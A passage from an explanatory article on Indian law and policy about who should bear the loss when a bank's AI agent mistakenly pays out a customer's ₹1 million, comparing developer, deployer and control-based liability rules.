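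New RBI rules on fraudulent electronic payments may not help her much either. Fox Mandal's *RBI Revises Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Transactions* (2026) states that they cover transactions "undertaken by customers" from 1 January 2027. In her case, the bank's own agent made the payment, and nobody had tricked it. The RBI's March draft proposed that customers lose nothing when their bank is negligent, according to caalley's *RBI proposes rules to protect bank customers from online fraud* (2026). The RBI could explicitly extend that principle to AI mistakes.

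A claim against the developer would be much harder. The product liability chapter of the Consumer Protection Act lets consumers claim compensation from the maker of a defective product. But the Act defines a product as something in a "gaseous, liquid, or solid state", which does not fit a model that a bank uses over the internet well. Its definition of harm covers injury and damage to other property, such as a kitchen fire caused by a faulty AI-controlled heater, but excludes "any commercial or economic loss". The customer has lost only money, so she would probably fail even if a commission accepted that the model was a product.

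She could also sue the developer for negligence. She would have to prove that it owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty and that the breach caused her loss. She has no contract with the developer, and courts in common-law countries, including India, are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses between strangers. The evidence she needs would also be in the developer's test records in the United States. She has little reason to sue the developer because her claim against the lender is easier.

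### What the lender could recover

After repaying the customer, the lender would want its suppliers to share the loss. It bought the model for a commercial purpose, so it could not use the Consumer Protection Act and would depend mainly on its supplier contracts.

A contract can shift a loss to the supplier or to the customer. In an indemnity, the supplier promises to cover certain losses. A liability cap limits what the supplier has to pay. Suppose the lender pays the developer ₹50,000 a month and the contract caps claims at three months' fees. Even if the lender proved that the model was at fault, it would recover at most ₹150,000 and bear the other ₹850,000 itself. It would recover nothing from the cloud provider, which promised only to keep the servers running.

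A large bank might negotiate a generous indemnity, but a small one usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms. These contracts bind only the companies that signed them, so a cap on the supplier's liability does not reduce what the bank owes its customer.

Under current law, the deployer bears most of the loss. This results from old rules on bank deposits, a definition of harm that excludes financial loss, and the developer's bargaining power, rather than from a decision by Parliament about AI.

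### The government's proposal for graded liability

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), drafted for MeitY by a committee under the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran, favoured "graded" liability. Each company's responsibility would depend on the function it performed, the level of risk it could anticipate and how much care it took.

Under that approach, the lender would probably bear the largest share of the loss. It was moving customers' money, which is obviously risky, without a confirmation step. The developer would bear some of the loss because it had not disclosed a known fault. The cloud provider would bear little or none.

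But the committee did not explain how much each factor should count, who should have to prove fault, or who pays a company's share if it cannot. Its examples of how to attribute "liability and responsibility" were transparency reports, audits and ways for users to complain. These are mostly duties, and none would cover the missing ₹1 million.

The committee listed "clear liability regimes" among the government's short-term tasks and recommended amending the IT Act to settle how liability applies to AI systems. It also thought that safe harbour would not protect many systems that generate or modify content.

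In December 2025, the government's Press Information Bureau (2025) said that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". This overstates their effect, because non-binding recommendations cannot forbid anything. The lender could not use the Guidelines to make the developer pay, so graded liability would need binding rules, most likely a new law.

### How each rule would change what companies do

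A new law could place the final loss on the developer, on the deployer, or on both, divided by how much control each had over the fault. The choice would also change which precautions each company takes.

Suppose 100 small lenders use the same model and each would make one mistaken ₹1 million payment a year if nobody took precautions. The developer can halve the number of mistakes by spending ₹2 million a year on retraining the model. Each lender can catch four-fifths of the remaining mistakes by phoning customers before large payments, at a cost of ₹200,000 a year. If each company takes only the precautions that save it money, the results are:

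| Who bears the loss | Who pays for one ₹1 million mistake | Precautions | Yearly cost of mistakes and precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer pays all of it | The developer retrains the model, but lenders do not phone | ₹52 million |
| Deployer | The lender pays all of it | Lenders phone, but the developer does not retrain | ₹40 million |
| Each according to its control | For example, ₹700,000 from the lender and ₹300,000 from the developer | Both | ₹32 million, plus the cost of proving fault |

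Bargaining could improve the first two results. A developer that bore every loss could require lenders to phone their customers as a condition of using the model. If the lenders bore every loss, retraining would save them a total of ₹10 million a year, more than the ₹2 million it costs. But each lender would save only ₹100,000, so none would pay for retraining alone. They would have to negotiate together, perhaps through a trade body.

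### Making the developer pay

The best reason to make the developer bear the loss is that only the developer can correct the model for everyone at once. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argued that strict liability would move the risk from society to the companies seeking vast revenues from AI.

Porcaro argued that American courts should treat advanced AI as "ultrahazardous", a category for activities that remain dangerous even when people take care. His reason was that nobody could entirely remove the risk AI creates for digital infrastructure. India has an even stricter doctrine. After a gas leak at a Delhi factory in December 1985, the Supreme Court held that a company engaged in a hazardous activity must compensate the people it harms, however careful it was. A judge might apply this to a model capable of breaking into hospital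 computer systems, but would be much less likely to apply it to a mistaken bank payment.

The main objection is that a lender may be unable to recover its loss from a foreign developer. The developer may have no assets in India, and its contract may send disputes to a court or arbitrator abroad. Recovering ₹1 million there could easily cost more than ₹1 million. The lender would then still bear the loss, while Indian developers, whom it can sue at home, would have to pay.

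For ordinary products, Section 86 of the Consumer Protection Act makes a seller liable when the manufacturer is not subject to Indian law or when nobody can enforce an order against the manufacturer. A similar rule for AI would let the lender claim compensation from an Indian company that resold the foreign model, but it would not help a lender that had bought access directly from the developer. Parliament could require foreign developers to keep a representative and insurance in India, though some might stop selling there.

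### Making the deployer pay

Deployer liability is the simplest rule for the victim, who knows which bank holds her account and doesn't have to find out which piece of software failed. The bank also decided to let the agent make payments and can limit their size. In the invented figures, this rule costs less than developer liability because a phone call catches more mistakes than retraining does.

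However, a small lender cannot inspect the model. It can test the agent before using it, but the developer may update the model a week later and introduce a fault the lender had no chance to find. The lender might be able to afford one lost payment of ₹1 million. If an update caused the same mistake in 200 accounts overnight, the lender would owe ₹200 million and could fail, and its customers might not get all their money back. Insurance could spread that risk, but the insurer could not inspect the model either.

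The law could partly answer this objection by leaving liability with the lender but requiring the developer to disclose known faults and give notice of updates. In the example, the lender would probably have added a confirmation step if the developer had warned it that the model sometimes treated questions as orders.

### Dividing the loss by control

If each company pays for harm caused by the part it controlled, the lender and the developer both have a reason to take care. The lender would be liable for leaving out a confirmation step, and the developer for not telling its customers about a known fault. This rule is also closest to the graded liability that MeitY's committee favoured.

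The weakness of this approach is that proving who was at fault would be expensive. An AI agent that gave a customer a wrong answer might give the right one when an expert repeats the question, because AI models do not always respond to the same words in the same way. The lender has the log of the conversation and the developer has the test results, and each would hire experts to argue that the other was to blame.

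That expense could defeat the purpose of the rule. In the example, the lender is trying to recover only ₹300,000 from the developer. If the case costs more than that, the lender will not sue. A developer that expects this has no reason to retrain its model, and the result is the same as under deployer liability.

The law could reduce the cost by presuming that the developer was at fault unless it produced its test results. It could also set fixed shares for small claims, which would avoid arguments about percentages. Fixed shares would be less fair, though, because a lender that phoned its customers would pay the same share of each loss as one that did not.

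The lender could repay the customer at once and then recover the developer's share. This would keep the simplicity of deployer liability and give the developer better incentives. But the contract in the example capped the developer's payments at ₹150,000, half of what it would owe. A law that divided losses by control would therefore have to limit such caps, at least in contracts with small deployers.

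### Which rule each kind of company would prefer

What would suit Airtel and other companies is an inference from their commercial interests.

Developers would probably prefer that deployers be liable, especially if developers could still cap their customers' claims against them. Large foreign developers might accept dividing liability according to control, since few small customers would pursue claims against them. Indian developers have more reason to fear strict liability for developers, because they have less money and claimants can reach them more easily.

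Most deployers would prefer developers to be liable, as long as the developers could be made to pay. A small lender might benefit more if liability were divided according to each party's control over the system and the developer had to prove it had taken care. The choice of rule would matter less to the biggest banks than to small ones, because big banks can demand indemnities and absorb an occasional loss.

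Deployer liability looks the most attractive option for a company that sells cloud services. The host would stay out of most disputes, and its customers would have a reason to buy its security and record-keeping tools, as long as the liability did not deter them from using AI. Dividing losses according to each party's control would also be tolerable for a host that only ran the servers, though both sides would want its records as evidence. It would be riskier for a host that also supplied the agent's access limits, because it could be partly responsible if those limits failed.

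Airtel's position is more complicated because it wants to sell applications as well as infrastructure. If Parliament extended the seller's liability in section 86 to AI, Airtel might have to pay for faults in any foreign model it resold. Sinha says Airtel also uses AI heavily, so a rule that held deployers liable would make it answer for its own agents' mistakes. Airtel would probably still accept that rule, since it is large enough to negotiate good terms with developers and stands to gain when other deployers buy protection.
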